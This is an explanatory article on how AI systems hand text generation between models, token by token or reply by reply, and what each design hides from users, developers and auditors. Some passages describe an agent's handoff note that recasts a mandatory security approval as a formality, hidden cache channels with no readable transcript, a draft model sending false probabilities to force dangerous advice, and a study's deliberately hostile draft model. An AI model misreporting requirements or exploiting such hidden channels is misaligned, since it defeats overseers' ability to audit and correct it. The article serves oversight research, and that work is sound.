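# Token-Level and Response-Level Handoff Between AI Models, and What Each Hides from Oversight

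## What passes from one model to another at a handoff

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Many AI products that look like a single model use several. A cheap, fast model may write most of a reply while a larger one writes the hard parts. A chat service may send one question to one model and the next question to another, and a programming assistant may begin a job with one model and finish it with another. A mixed output is a text or other piece of work that more than one model contributed to. A handoff is the point where one model stops deciding what comes next and another starts.

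Handoffs are usually meant to save money, since large models cost more to run and most of a reply is easy to write. *TokenRouter* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a method that matches the quality of a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) while using that model for only 5% of the text and a model with 1.5 billion parameters for the rest. Choosing one model per question instead meant sending around 40% of questions to the large one.

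The word "handoff" comes from older trades. Air traffic centres hand off an aircraft when control of it passes from one to the other, and doctors hand off patients, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out. In a medical definition quoted in *What every intensivist should know about handovers in the intensive care unit*, information about the patient passes between professionals along with control or responsibility. Control can pass smoothly while information is lost, as when a night shift takes over a ward without hearing about a patient's allergy. Writers on AI risk also use "handoff" for people handing trust or decisions over to AI systems, as in *Types of handoff to AIs*, but here it means only a switch from one model to another.

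In *The Concept of Handoff as a Model for Ethical Analysis and Design*, Mulligan and Nissenbaum argue that replacing one component of a system with another that performs the same function can still change the system ethically and politically. They mainly have in mind AI taking over work from people, but the point also applies to a switch between models, since two models that can do the same job can differ in what they refuse, what they get wrong and who is accountable for them.

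### How a language model produces text

Models process text in units called tokens. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and 100 tokens are roughly 75 English words.

To produce the next token, a model takes in a prefix, which is all the text it has been given so far. Its output is a probability distribution: a number for every token in its vocabulary, saying how likely that token is to come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the prefix "So long and thanks for". Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with smaller numbers for "your" and "that". The software running the model then picks one token, either the likeliest or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the prefix. The model runs again on the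 longer prefix. In symbols, each step computes

P(wₜ | w₁, w₂, …, wₜ₋₁),

the probability of token number t given all the tokens before it.

A handoff can happen between any two tokens, because nothing in this loop requires the same model to run twice in a row. The prefix doesn't record where its tokens came from, and the model computes the next token the same way whether a person, the model itself, or another model wrote them. If the two models split text into tokens differently, the receiving side has to tokenize the text again.

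### Seven tokens, two models

Suppose a patient asks about a medicine and gets the reply "Do not take this with alcohol." In ordinary English, each word or punctuation mark is usually one token. In the University of New Mexico's introduction to the subject, "I would like to buy a train ticket to Tokyo, please." is counted as 13 tokens. Counted the same way, the reply to the patient has seven, including the full stop.

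Suppose a small model writes "Do" and its distribution for the next token is split between "not" and "take". The system calls a large model, which produces "not". The small model then continues from "Do not" and writes the remaining five tokens. Passing a single decision to another model, usually because of uncertainty, is called deferral. In *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models*, Shen, Lang and colleagues (2024) trained a small general model to defer individual tokens of medical answers to a medically trained model ten times its size.

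A model's share of the tokens is a poor guide to how much it contributes to the meaning. The small model wrote six of the reply's seven tokens (86%), and the large model wrote one (14%). Removing the large model's token reverses the advice, so that the patient reads "Do take this with alcohol." Removing the small model's "this" leaves the advice intact.

Each model's share in the meaning is hard to measure because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the small model would have written "not" anyway, the large one changed nothing. If the small model had instead begun with "Avoid", the sentence would never have reached a point where one word could reverse it. The evidence needed to settle this is often lost. In R-Stitch, one of the methods that Fu and colleagues implemented, the system discards a token from the small model when it is too uncertain, and the large model generates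 a replacement. Unless someone has saved the discarded token, nobody can tell later whether the large model corrected a mistake or produced the same token.

The finished sentence doesn't show which model produced which token. Two models can divide seven tokens between them in 2⁷ = 128 ways, including two in which one model produces them all, and the resulting sentence is the same in every case. Identifying the actual division requires an authorship record, which is stored data on which model produced which part.

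### Four questions that describe a handoff

Handoff mechanisms vary widely, but four facts characterize any handoff: who or what decides to switch, what the sender passes on, whether the receiver may reject or edit it, and what the system records.

A router, which is a rule or a model that picks the next model, may decide when to switch. The outgoing model may also decide, as in learned deferral, or a person may. Several programming tools let the user change models mid-job by typing a command. A fixed event may also trigger the switch, such as a refusal by the model that the user asked for.

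An outgoing model may pass on anything from everything to almost nothing. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, compared four arrangements for coding agents, which are models that do programming jobs in many steps by reading files, running tools and editing code. The incoming model got one of four things: the full record of the work so far, a summary by the outgoing model, a summary it wrote itself from the full record, or no record. It always got the files as the outgoing model had left them. Without a record, the incoming model can examine the outgoing model's work but has no account of the reasons for it.

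A handoff can also pass more than text. While a model processes a prefix, it stores intermediate calculations for every token in the KV cache (for "key-value"). *KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) describes how, when only text passes, the receiving model starts from the words and the sender's internal calculations are lost. If the two models share an architecture, the system can pass the cache itself, and the receiver continues as though it had made those calculations.

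A cache can carry facts that no message between the two models contains. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) gave a sending model four made-up pairings of names and code words, and gave the receiving model only a multiple-choice question about them. With the right cache, one receiving model answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache built from pairings irrelevant to the question, it got 23 to 25% right, about the same as guessing among four options. The benefit mostly vanished on standard test problems that the receiver could solve alone. In the main family of models tested, a cache from the wrong problem did about as well there as the right one. A system may therefore pass caches between models without much useful information getting through.

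Handoff designs differ in whether the receiving model can reject what it is given. In *TokenRouter*, software for running several models together, the receiving model by default accepts every token passed to it. The small model in the medicine example has no step at which it could reject "not", because the word is already part of its prefix. In other designs, a large model checks each token that a small one proposes and rejects some of them. A developer whose software sits between two models may also have little freedom to edit what passes between them. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that newer Claude models tie stored reasoning to everything earlier in the conversation, so a request that alters an earlier message can fail with an error.

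Systems differ most in what they record about a handoff. *XFlow* (2026) describes a language for programming workflows with several agents, in which each handoff includes the condition that triggers it, the agent or role that takes over and, optionally, a reason. In one example, a publisher takes over once a review has passed, because the approved brief is ready for release. The system stores the change of responsibility as data that someone can audit. At the other extreme, *TokenRouter* has the same external interface as a server running one model, however many models it uses. A record of the switches then exists only if the company running the system chose to store one.

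### From one token to a whole task

The smallest unit of output between handoffs is the system's granularity. It runs from a single token up to a complete job.

| Unit between handoffs | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| Token | A patient asks about a medicine. A small model writes the answer and a large one supplies the word "not". |
| Span (a few words to a few paragraphs) | A student asks for help with homework. A general model explains the method and a mathematics model writes the formula in the middle. |
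| Reply | A traveller asks for the capital of Peru and a small model answers. The traveller then asks for a two-week itinerary and a large model answers. |
| Session (a whole conversation) | A customer types "my bill is wrong". A sorting model passes the conversation to a billing assistant, which keeps it to the end. |
| Task | An assistant that is arranging a trip sends another agent to look for flights and gets back a list. |

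In the familiar case, a model takes over a whole reply. ChatGPT and the programming tool Cursor both direct each question to one of several models, which writes the entire answer. Handing over a session differs from handing over a task mainly in who then talks to the user. Docker's *Handoff Tool* documentation defines a handoff as giving the conversation to another agent, which from then on deals with the user directly, whereas delegating a task means sending out a piece of work and collecting the result.

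Granularity sets the minimum length of text a model writes before a handoff, but it is a poor guide to the typical length. Some token-level methods take control back from the large model after exactly one token. R-Stitch lets the large model continue until that model's uncertainty drops, which may take a whole phrase. The number of places where a switch could have happened does depend on granularity. A 300-token reply has 299 gaps between tokens, and each is a possible handoff under token-level switching, while none is under reply-level switching.

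### Hidden from whom

Whether something is hidden depends on who is looking, and four kinds of overseer matter here. The user reads the reply. The developer writes software that sends requests to a model over the internet and receives the reply, along with any other data the provider returns. The operator runs the models and the router. The outside auditor, who might be a regulator, an independent researcher or an expert witness, works from what the operator hands over, often long after the event. One company can be both developer and operator, in which case the distinction between the two doesn't apply.

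A model's provider, the developers who build on the model, and the users of their apps have different access to its reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that developers never receive this raw text. They get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on many models. They also get an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which only Anthropic's servers can decrypt and which the developer's software must send back unchanged on later turns. The user of the developer's app may never learn that this reasoning exists.

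Access to the exchanged data is not always enough for oversight, either. When models exchange a KV cache, the operator has the entire cache on its own machines, but Cheng and colleagues observe that the exchange leaves no transcript that a person can read directly.

A handoff can hide which model acted, why control switched, and what the earlier model knew or reasoned. Learning one of these does not give an overseer the others. In the medicine example, a log might record that the large model wrote the second token, but not whether the small model was uncertain, a rule sends all drug questions to the large model, or the small model's server was briefly busy. An auditor would draw quite different conclusions from each of these reasons. Even a log that records both the model and the reason could omit the small model's probabilities for "not" and "take", which are the best available evidence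 of how close the patient came to getting the opposite advice.

Commercial systems differ in what they pass on at a handoff. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, a conversation that moves to its Claude Fable 5.2 model keeps the reasoning of earlier models. When a conversation moves from Fable 5.2 to a model outside that version, Fable 5.2's reasoning is dropped, and the request still succeeds, with the new model answering without that reasoning. A developer who switched models by hand knows which model acted and why. The response also lists the dropped pieces, but the developer cannot read their contents.

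Even a handoff written in plain text can hide a requirement from an auditor. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewing agent that finds a security approval missing, which means a document must not be sent. The note to the next agent mentions the approval but calls it a formality to complete afterwards, and the next agent asks to send the document. An auditor who has only the note cannot tell that the approval was ever a condition for sending the document.

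## Token-level handoff by routing and blending

Two models can produce a reply together, token by token, through routing or blending. In routing, the system chooses one model to generate each token, so every token comes from a single model, even if nobody records which. In blending, every model computes probabilities for the next token, and the system combines them into one distribution and picks the token from it, so the token may not be attributable to any single model. Speculative decoding, in which a large model checks tokens drafted by a small one, also mixes models at the token level but follows different rules.

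### A variable for the author of each token

A convenient notation comes from Co-LLM, a 2024 method by Shen and colleagues in which a small model defers tokens to a specialist. Its models are long out of date, but the notation still fits newer routing methods. The variable Zₜ indicates which model writes token t of the reply. With one small "base" model and one "assistant", Zₜ = 0 if the base model writes the token and Zₜ = 1 if the assistant does.

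Statisticians call such a variable latent because it never appears in the data. A medical textbook, for example, shows which word comes next in a sentence but not which of two language models should write it.

Co-LLM gets the probability of deferral from the base model's internal state. When the base model processes a prefix, it produces a list of numbers, hₜ, that summarises the text so far. Co-LLM adds one more list of the same length, θ, whose values training sets. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with a standard function called the sigmoid, σ:

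P(Zₜ = 1 | prefix) = σ(θ · hₜ).

If the result is above a threshold η, the assistant writes the token, so a lower η sends more tokens to the assistant. Shen and colleagues picked η for each task by trying several values on a small set of practice questions. The formula uses the text so far but not who wrote it, so the same prefix gives the same deferral probability.

Nobody has to label the tokens that deserve deferral. Training raises the probability that the pair as a whole gives to the word that really comes next:

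P(word) = (1 − d) × P_base(word) + d × P_assistant(word),

where d is the deferral probability. Suppose the training text contains the earlier example, "Do not take this with alcohol." After "Do", the base model gives "not" a probability of 0.3 and the assistant gives it 0.6. The pair's probability for "not" is then 0.3 + 0.3d. It grows with d, so training pushes d up at this point. Where the two models give the right word equal probability, d makes no difference, and where the base model does better, training pushes d down. The base model's own parameters change during training as well. The assistant's stay fixed, and training needs only the probability that the assistant gives to the correct word, so the assistant can be a model that another company runs.

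In practice, Shen and colleagues initialized θ by marking the positions where the assistant's most likely token was right and the base model's was wrong, and fitting θ to those marks. Training could then depart from the marks. On GSM8k, a set of school word problems, the full method got 45% right, compared with 40% for a version that kept the marks fixed.

Tests of each model alone poorly predicted how the pair would perform. On the MATH competition problems, a fine-tuned general model with 7 billion parameters got 7.6% right and a mathematics model with 34 billion got 6.3%, but together they got 24.5%. Part of that gap arose because the mathematics model had not been trained to answer questions and did badly whenever it had to write a whole solution. A mixture can also do worse than its parts. When the system switched at random between a 7-billion and a 70-billion model, it scored 17% on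 GSM8k, half of what the fine-tuned small model scored alone. An overseer who has safety or accuracy results for each component therefore still has to test the combination, using the same switching rule.

Shen and colleagues point out that some deferrals change nothing, but others do lasting damage. In their example, a recipe for a Georgian dish turns into an endless list of chopped herbs after one faulty token, which the base model had no way to go back and remove.

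### When to call the large model

A routing rule balances the harm of a small model's mistake against the penalty for using a better model. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (Rayan and Tewari, 2025) formalizes this tradeoff for a single token. If the system keeps the small model's prediction, it incurs whatever loss that prediction causes. If it defers to an expert, which may be a larger model or a person, it incurs a penalty that can be fixed or can include the expert's own errors. A small-model token in a log therefore doesn't show that the system rated the token as reliable, because the penalty for deferring may have been too high.

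The loss from a token is unknown while the reply is still under way, so each method needs a stand-in for it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *R-Stitch*, use entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. They divide it by its largest possible value so that it always lies between 0 and 1:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_V log p_V) / log V,

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p₁ to p_V are their probabilities. H is 0 when one token has all the probability, and 1 when every token is equally likely. The small model begins. When its H rises above a threshold τ, the system throws away its token and the large model takes over. When the large model's own H falls to τ or below, control returns to the small model.

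Chen and colleagues mainly tested thresholds of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.03. These look tiny because dividing by log V measures uncertainty relative to a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that after "Do" the small model gives "take" a probability of 0.7 and "not" 0.3, and that its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Then H is about 0.053, only a twentieth of the maximum, even though the model is unsure between two opposite pieces of advice. This exceeds all three thresholds, so the large model takes over. At τ = 0.03, a choice between two tokens triggers a switch once the less likely one reaches about 11%.

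Chen and colleagues have some evidence that entropy tracks risk. They took competition problems that the large model solved and the small one failed, and looked for the first small-model token from which the large model could no longer continue to a correct answer. Entropy just before those tokens was higher than average. Most tokens had an entropy of exactly zero, which is why the small model can write so much of the text.

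But entropy measures uncertainty, and a model can be confident and wrong. If the small model gave "take" 0.99 and "not" 0.01, H would be about 0.005. With a threshold of 0.02 or 0.03, the system would keep "take" and the patient would get the dangerous sentence. With a threshold of 0.001, the large model would step in, but it would also do so at many harmless tokens.

CITER and R2R train a router to recognise the tokens that matter. CITER calls the large model when its router has low confidence in the small model's token. R2R's router predicts whether the small model's token would change the path of the reasoning. *FutureBridge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that R2R creates training examples by taking the most likely token from each model, having the large model continue from both, and using a checker to decide whether the small model's choice changed that path. The models may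 disagree about "so" and "therefore" without affecting the answer, and R2R should learn to leave such cases to the small model. A trained router can in principle catch a confident mistake that entropy would miss. It can also fail on kinds of text that its training didn't cover, and its decisions are harder to interpret than a single entropy score.

Routers can also be trained to account for speed. Chen and colleagues did this in R-Stitch⁺, a second version of their method whose router acts only on uncertain tokens. They rewarded the router for correct answers and reduced the reward when a correct answer took longer. If the router leaves an uncertain token with the small model, an auditor can't easily tell whether it predicted that the token was fine or that switching wasn't worth the delay.

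FutureBridge separates the decision to consult a second model from the choice of token. It consults the second model when the small model's entropy exceeds a threshold that only 1% of cases exceeded on practice problems, up to eight times per problem. Each model then proposes its eight most likely tokens. Removing duplicates leaves about 13 candidates, and a third component, the reranker, picks one. The small model then continues from that token.

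The reranker is trained to favor tokens that the small model can use. Li and colleagues took correct solutions written by the large model, inserted each candidate token, and measured the probability that the small model then gave the rest of the solution. They trained the reranker to predict that score from the text so far. With a 1.7-billion-parameter small model and a 32-billion-parameter large one, average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems rose from 37.3% for the small model alone to 50.4%. Choosing the candidate that the large model rated most likely instead gave 47.2%. The system called the large model only 4.8 times per problem on average, and each call determined one token.

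Zₜ has no obvious value here. The small model's uncertainty prompted the call, either or both models may have proposed the token, and the reranker chose it. A log that named only "the large model" for that position would omit the roles of the small model and the reranker.

| Method | What brings in the large model | When control returns |
|---|---|---|
| Co-LLM | Learned deferral probability above η | After one token |
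| CITER | Router has low confidence in the small model's token | After one token |
| R2R | Router predicts that the small model's token would change the reasoning | After one token |
| R-Stitch | Small model's entropy above τ | When the large model's entropy falls to τ or below |
| FutureBridge | Small model's entropy in roughly the top 1% | At once, since the large model only proposes candidates |

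### One trip through TokenRouter

These methods began as research code that was often slow. The R-Stitch implementation could handle only one request at a time. Fu and colleagues' TokenRouter software runs several of the methods for many users at once and processes 2 to 64 times as many tokens per second as earlier implementations. Production services still mostly choose a model per question or per conversation, but speed is becoming a weaker reason to do so.

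TokenRouter runs each model in its own server program with its own KV cache. A developer adds a routing method by writing three functions called route, send and receive. The medicine example under R-Stitch, with τ = 0.03, shows what these functions do.

The small model has written "Do". At the next step, it gives "take" a probability of 0.7 and "not" 0.3, and provisionally picks "take". The route function runs after every such step, with access to the model's probabilities, its internal state and the token it has just picked. It returns zero to keep the request on the current server, or the number of another model's server to move it there. Here the entropy of 0.053 is above the threshold, so the function returns the large model's number.

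The send function then builds a message containing an identifier for the request, any tokens the large model has not yet received, a marker for the position in the text, and a flag for whether the reply is finished. For R-Stitch, send first cuts off the doubtful token, so "take" never reaches the large model's server. The small model's server marks the request as pending and keeps its cache so it can resume.

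On the large model's side, the receive function adds the new tokens to its copy of the text. The large model processes them itself, gives "take" 0.4 and "not" 0.6, and writes "not". Its own route function runs next. The entropy of these probabilities is about 0.058, still above the threshold, so the large model keeps control for now. Under CITER, R2R or Co-LLM, it would have handed control back right after "not".

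Once the text reads "Do not", the next word is much easier to predict, so the large model's entropy drops and `route` returns the small model's number. The large model's server then sends the same kind of message back with the new text, and the small model's server resumes the pending request.

### How much the large model really writes

Fu and colleagues say R2R needs the large model for only 5% of tokens, while choosing a model per question needs it for around 40% of questions. They mention this comparison in passing and report no test of it.

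Other figures for R2R suggest a larger share. Its original experiments paired DeepSeek models with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and question-answering tests. The pair performed about as well as the large model and ran 2.8 times as fast, using 5.6 billion parameters per token on average. If the small model runs for every token and the large one for a share p of them, then

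1.5 + 32p = 5.6,

which makes p about 13%. The 5% may come from an easier test or a different setting of the router.

Fu and colleagues' own speed test used R2R's official router with a different pair of models, of 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, and the router called the large model even more often, after 35% of the small model's steps. The large model writes one token per call, so it wrote about 35% of the text. A weaker small model would plausibly lead to more calls, though the test doesn't isolate that cause.

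The original comparison also sets a share of questions against a share of tokens. Forty percent of questions could be well over 40% of the text if hard questions get longer answers. The number of handoffs within a reply depends on how much text each routing decision covers, as well as on the large model's share. If the large model writes 5% of a 300-token reply one token at a time, it writes 15 tokens and there are about 30 handoffs. At 35%, it writes 105 tokens and there are about 210 handoffs. With one model per question, there are no handoffs within the reply, even when the large model writes all of it. An overseer therefore learns little from a claim that a service "uses the large model for 5% of tokens" without also knowing the model pair, the type of question and the router's settings.

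### Blending, where no single model writes the token

Now suppose that the system runs both models after "Do" and averages their probabilities with equal weight.

| Next token | Small model | Large model | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| take | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| not | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |

If the system uses greedy choice, always picking the most likely token, it writes "take", and the patient reads "Do take this with alcohol." The large model alone would have written "not", so a router that called it here would have produced the safe sentence. Under blending, the large model also ran and contributed, but the small model favored "take" by a wider margin than the large model favored "not". "Not" would win only if the large model's weight exceeded two thirds.

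The main alternative to averaging is multiplying. The products are 0.28 for "take" and 0.18 for "not", which become 0.61 and 0.39 after rescaling to add up to 1. "Take" is still the more likely token, but multiplication lets either model nearly rule out a token by giving it a very low probability. In such cases, the choice of formula can matter more than the choice of models. If the large model had given "take" only 0.01 and "not" 0.99, an equal average would leave "take" with a probability of 0.355, while multiplication would leave it with about 0.02.

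Contrastive decoding, which Shen and colleagues compared with Co-LLM, subtracts a small model's scores from a large one's before choosing the next token. The scores are logarithms of the probabilities, up to a constant, so subtracting them amounts to dividing the probabilities. In its simplest form, the method would rate "take" at 0.4/0.7, or 0.57, and "not" at 0.6/0.3, or 2, so it would choose "not". The small model helped select "not" by giving it a low probability, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two models wrote the word.

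Shen and colleagues also tested proxy tuning, which shifts a large model's scores by the difference between a tuned small model's scores and an untuned one's, so three models affect every token. A 300-token reply takes 300 runs of the large model and 600 of the small ones, whereas Co-LLM with 30% deferral would need 90 runs of the large model and 300 of the small one. Proxy tuning did better on GSM8k when all the models came from one family, scoring 52.5% against Co-LLM's 45%. When they combined a general small model with a mathematics model, proxy tuning fell to 30% and Co-LLM scored 43.5%.

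Co-LLM could also blend its models by averaging over both values of Zₜ while it writes, as it does in training. Shen and colleagues decided against this for everyday use because every model would have to run for every token, and because they valued being able to see which model wrote what. The distinction between routing and blending is sometimes unclear. For example, FusionRoute, as Li and colleagues describe it, picks one expert per token and then adjusts that expert's scores with a second set.

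Routing can produce exactly the same token probabilities as blending. If a router tosses a fair coin after "Do" to choose a model, then draws a token at random from that model's distribution, the chance of "take" is ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.55, the same as in the equal average. No statistical test on the text could tell the two systems apart, even over many replies. But each token comes from a single model only in the coin-tossing system. TokenRouter supports a similar method called ME, which chooses a model after every token according to fixed weights.

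The equivalence depends on drawing tokens at random. Under greedy decoding, the averaging system always writes "take", while the coin-tossing system writes it half the time.

A blended token has no single author, but its probability can be divided between the models. The small model supplied 0.35 of the 0.55 behind "take", or about 64%, and the large model supplied the other 36%. This split is easy to calculate if someone has saved both distributions and the weights. But it is a poor basis for blame, because a 36% share makes the large model look substantially responsible for the mistake even though it favoured the other word.

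### Who could see the switches

TokenRouter looks from outside like a server with a single model, so a developer can swap it in without changing any code. Fu and colleagues count this as a convenience. But neither the developer nor the user learns from the standard exchange that a different model wrote the second word of the reply, or that "take" was considered.

In Fu and colleagues' test, a step of the small model took 6 milliseconds and a step of the large one took 27.9, so a developer who receives the reply token by token might notice pauses where the large model was used. Network delays and the grouping of many users' requests would blur this pattern, so timing is not a reliable form of disclosure.

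The developer also can't see the threshold, which affects quality as well as cost. Chen and colleagues tested R-Stitch with a 32-billion-parameter large model on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. At τ = 0.001, the two models got 90% right and took 289 seconds per problem, compared with 73% and 144 seconds at τ = 0.03. An operator trying to cut costs could make that change overnight without changing the models or the interface, and users would notice only that the answers were faster and somewhat worse.

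The operator is much better placed to record Zₜ. TokenRouter's route function already produces a destination after every step, so the operator only has to log it. Recording the entropy or the router's score too would preserve part of the reason for the switch. A useful record of a blended system is larger because it must include the weights and each model's probabilities for at least the most likely tokens.

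The published systems do not appear to keep such a log. Shen and colleagues tracked Zₜ well enough to highlight the assistant's tokens in sample answers and count how often the base model deferred. Li and colleagues counted calls to the large model. But the papers on Co-LLM, R-Stitch, FutureBridge and TokenRouter describe no lasting record of which model wrote each token. TokenRouter's standard message between servers has no field for authorship, though a developer can add one. A company running these methods may well keep its own records.

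An auditor can sometimes work out which model produced each token without a log. Co-LLM's deferral probability depends only on the text so far, so someone with the finished reply, the base model, θ and η could run the base model over the reply once and recover nearly every Zₜ, though small differences in computer arithmetic might flip a few values close to the threshold. R-Stitch allows much the same reconstruction with both models and τ. This works only if the operator has kept the exact versions that were running that day. It fails for a system that chose its models at random, unless the operator also saved the random choices.

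## When one model drafts and another checks each token

In token routing, each model has to continue from whatever token the other supplied, but speculative decoding adds a check. A small draft model writes a few tokens ahead, a large target model compares them with its own probabilities, and the system keeps only the tokens that pass. Two teams devised the method independently: Leviathan, Kalman and Matias at Google (*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, 2022) and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (*Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, 2023). *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Google now uses it for the AI Overviews in its search results, so many people have read text that a second model drafted.

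The method has two versions. Exact verification gives each possible output the same probability it would have if the target model had worked alone, while relaxed verification allows some deviation from those probabilities to gain speed.

### One round of drafting and checking

A large model spends most of its running time moving its parameters from memory to the processor and comparatively little on arithmetic, so checking five positions in a text takes about as long as generating one token. Ordinary generation can't use this spare capacity because each token depends on the ones before it. A draft supplies guesses for the upcoming tokens, which lets the large model check them together.

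Call the draft model's distribution p and the target's q. (Leviathan and colleagues use the letters the other way round.) One round goes like this:

1. The draft model writes k tokens, one after another.
2. The target model runs once on the prefix and all k drafted tokens. This gives its own distribution for each drafted position and for the position after the last one.
3. The system goes through the drafted tokens from left to right and accepts each token x with probability min(1, q(x)/p(x)).
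4. At the first rejection, it throws away the remaining drafted tokens and draws a replacement from the distribution r below.
5. If all k tokens pass, it draws one extra token from the target's last distribution.

The replacement distribution covers only the tokens that the target rates as more likely than the draft does:

r(x) = max(0, q(x) − p(x)) / Σ max(0, q(y) − p(y)),

where the sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary. A round produces at least one token and at most k + 1.

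Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues tried this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that takes 14.1 milliseconds per token on its own. Their draft model had 4 billion parameters and took 1.8 milliseconds per token. With four drafted tokens, a round takes roughly 4 × 1.8 + 14.1 = 21.3 milliseconds and yields up to five tokens, which would take Chinchilla alone 70.5 milliseconds. The system rejects some drafted tokens, so the measured average was 7.5 milliseconds per token for news summaries and 5.7 for computer programs. Code may be faster because it contains stock phrases that a small model can guess easily.

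### Why the text follows the target model

Take the medicine example again. After "Do", the draft gives "take" a probability of 0.7 and "not" 0.3, while the target gives them 0.4 and 0.6. If the draft proposes "take", the system accepts it with probability 0.4/0.7, or about 57%. If the draft proposes "not", the ratio is 0.6/0.3 = 2, so the system always accepts. The difference q − p is −0.3 for "take" and +0.3 for "not", so every replacement is "not". In 100 typical replies:

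| Draft proposes | Result of the check | Word in the reply | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| take | accepted | take | 40 |
| take | rejected and replaced | not | 30 |
| not | accepted | not | 30 |

"Take" appears 40 times and "not" 60 times, exactly as the target's own probabilities require.

The general proof follows the same bookkeeping. A token x can enter the text in two ways. In the first, the draft proposes it and the system accepts it, which has probability

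p(x) × min(1, q(x)/p(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)).

In the second, the system rejects the draft's proposal and then draws x as the replacement. The chance of a rejection is 1 − Σ min(p(y), q(y)). Since the target's probabilities add up to 1, this equals Σ [q(y) − min(p(y), q(y))], which is the same as Σ max(0, q(y) − p(y)), the bottom line of the formula for r. Multiplying the chance of a rejection by r(x) therefore cancels that bottom line and leaves

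max(0, q(x) − p(x)) = q(x) − min(p(x), q(x)).

The probabilities of the two ways add up to q(x). This holds at every position, whatever text comes before it, so every complete reply is as likely as it would be from the target alone.

The chance of a rejection is the total variation distance between p and q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Here it is 0.3, so the system accepts 70% of drafted tokens at this position.

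Leviathan and colleagues point out that even a draft model that picks tokens at random would leave the output unchanged. But the proof requires p to be the distribution from which the drafted token was drawn. Suppose a draft model always proposes "take" but reports probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The ratio is then 0.4/0.4 = 1, so the system accepts every time, and every patient reads "Do take this with alcohol." This can hardly happen when the operator's own software draws the token from the draft model's output, but it could if another company ran the draft model and sent tokens with false probabilities.

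An operator can avoid the problem by ignoring the draft's probabilities. The system accepts a proposed token x with probability q(x), and otherwise draws from q with x removed. Any other token y then appears with probability (1 − q(x)) × q(y)/(1 − q(x)) = q(y), so the output again follows the target, whatever the draft proposed. This is slower, because in the example the system would accept only 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 46% of drafted tokens instead of 70%. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, has a *rejection sampler* that must handle drafts without probabilities anyway, because some drafting methods copy phrases from earlier text and produce no probabilities.

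### Who wrote an accepted token

In the table above, the draft model first produced "not" in 30 replies, and the replacement step produced it in the other 30. A record of each token's source would attribute "not" to each model in half the replies.

A different draft model might always propose "not". The system accepts it 60% of the time and otherwise replaces it with "take". The same record now attributes every "not" to the draft model and every "take" to the target model, but the patient's chance of getting the dangerous advice is still 40%. The record correctly shows which model first produced the word, but this has no bearing on how likely the word was.

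For oversight, the target model is better regarded as the author. It computes its probabilities for a position from the text before that position, so the drafted word there can't sway it the way a phone's suggestion can sway a person to accept a word that is good enough. The draft model affects how many tokens the system accepts in each round, and so how fast the reply appears, but not the distribution of the text.

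The choice of draft model can still change a single reply. A patient who read "take" might have read "not" if the system had used another draft model, because the random draws would have come out differently. The draft model may therefore have affected what happened to this patient without making the harm any more likely.

Exact verification is much easier to test than token routing, where the operator has to test the pair of models as a whole. Under exact verification, safety results for the target model still apply when a draft model is attached, as long as the software does what the proof assumes.

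### A test at temperature zero

Real software departs from the proof in at least one respect. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and checking several tokens in one run changes the order. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one ranks first, and all the text after it may then differ. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues therefore did not expect identical texts, so they compared scores. Chinchilla solved 45.1% of a set of programming problems alone and 47.0% with the draft model. vLLM's *Speculative Decoding* documentation also warns about rounding and adds that the number of requests the server handles at once can alter the output.

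In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (June 2026), Kadadekar tested whether a badly behaved draft model could affect safety in practice. Temperature controls randomness, and at zero a model always picks its most likely token. The system therefore accepts a drafted token only if it is also the target model's most likely token. In the medicine example, that token is "not", so the system always rejects "take".

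The test used three pairs of small models from the Llama and Qwen families, with targets of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each pair answered 953 prompts, and each target also answered them alone. The prompts included 100 plainly harmful requests, 120 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), and several hundred questions about bias, common misconceptions and general knowledge. Under exact verification, the pair's answer differed from the target's own in 267 of 2,859 cases (9.34%), which Kadadekar attributes to rounding. Only 10 of those differences changed the result from the program that scored safety. The three targets refused 79%, 97% and 98% of the harmful requests, both alone and with a draft model.

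Kadadekar then trained a hostile draft model. The training data came from pairs of replies in which people had marked the less harmful one as better. Kadadekar reversed the marks and trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 12,800 of these pairs. On its own, this model refused 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the ordinary version. When it drafted for an unmodified 3-billion-parameter target, all 4,006 outputs were byte-for-byte identical to those produced with the ordinary draft.

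That figure compares one draft with another, so it doesn't contradict the 9.34%, which compares drafting with no drafting. The target probably rounds in the same way whichever model wrote the draft, since it checks the same number of tokens per run. The 4,006 outputs include more than one per prompt, because they come from the 953 prompts under two acceptance settings, plus 420 of the safety prompts at five draft lengths.

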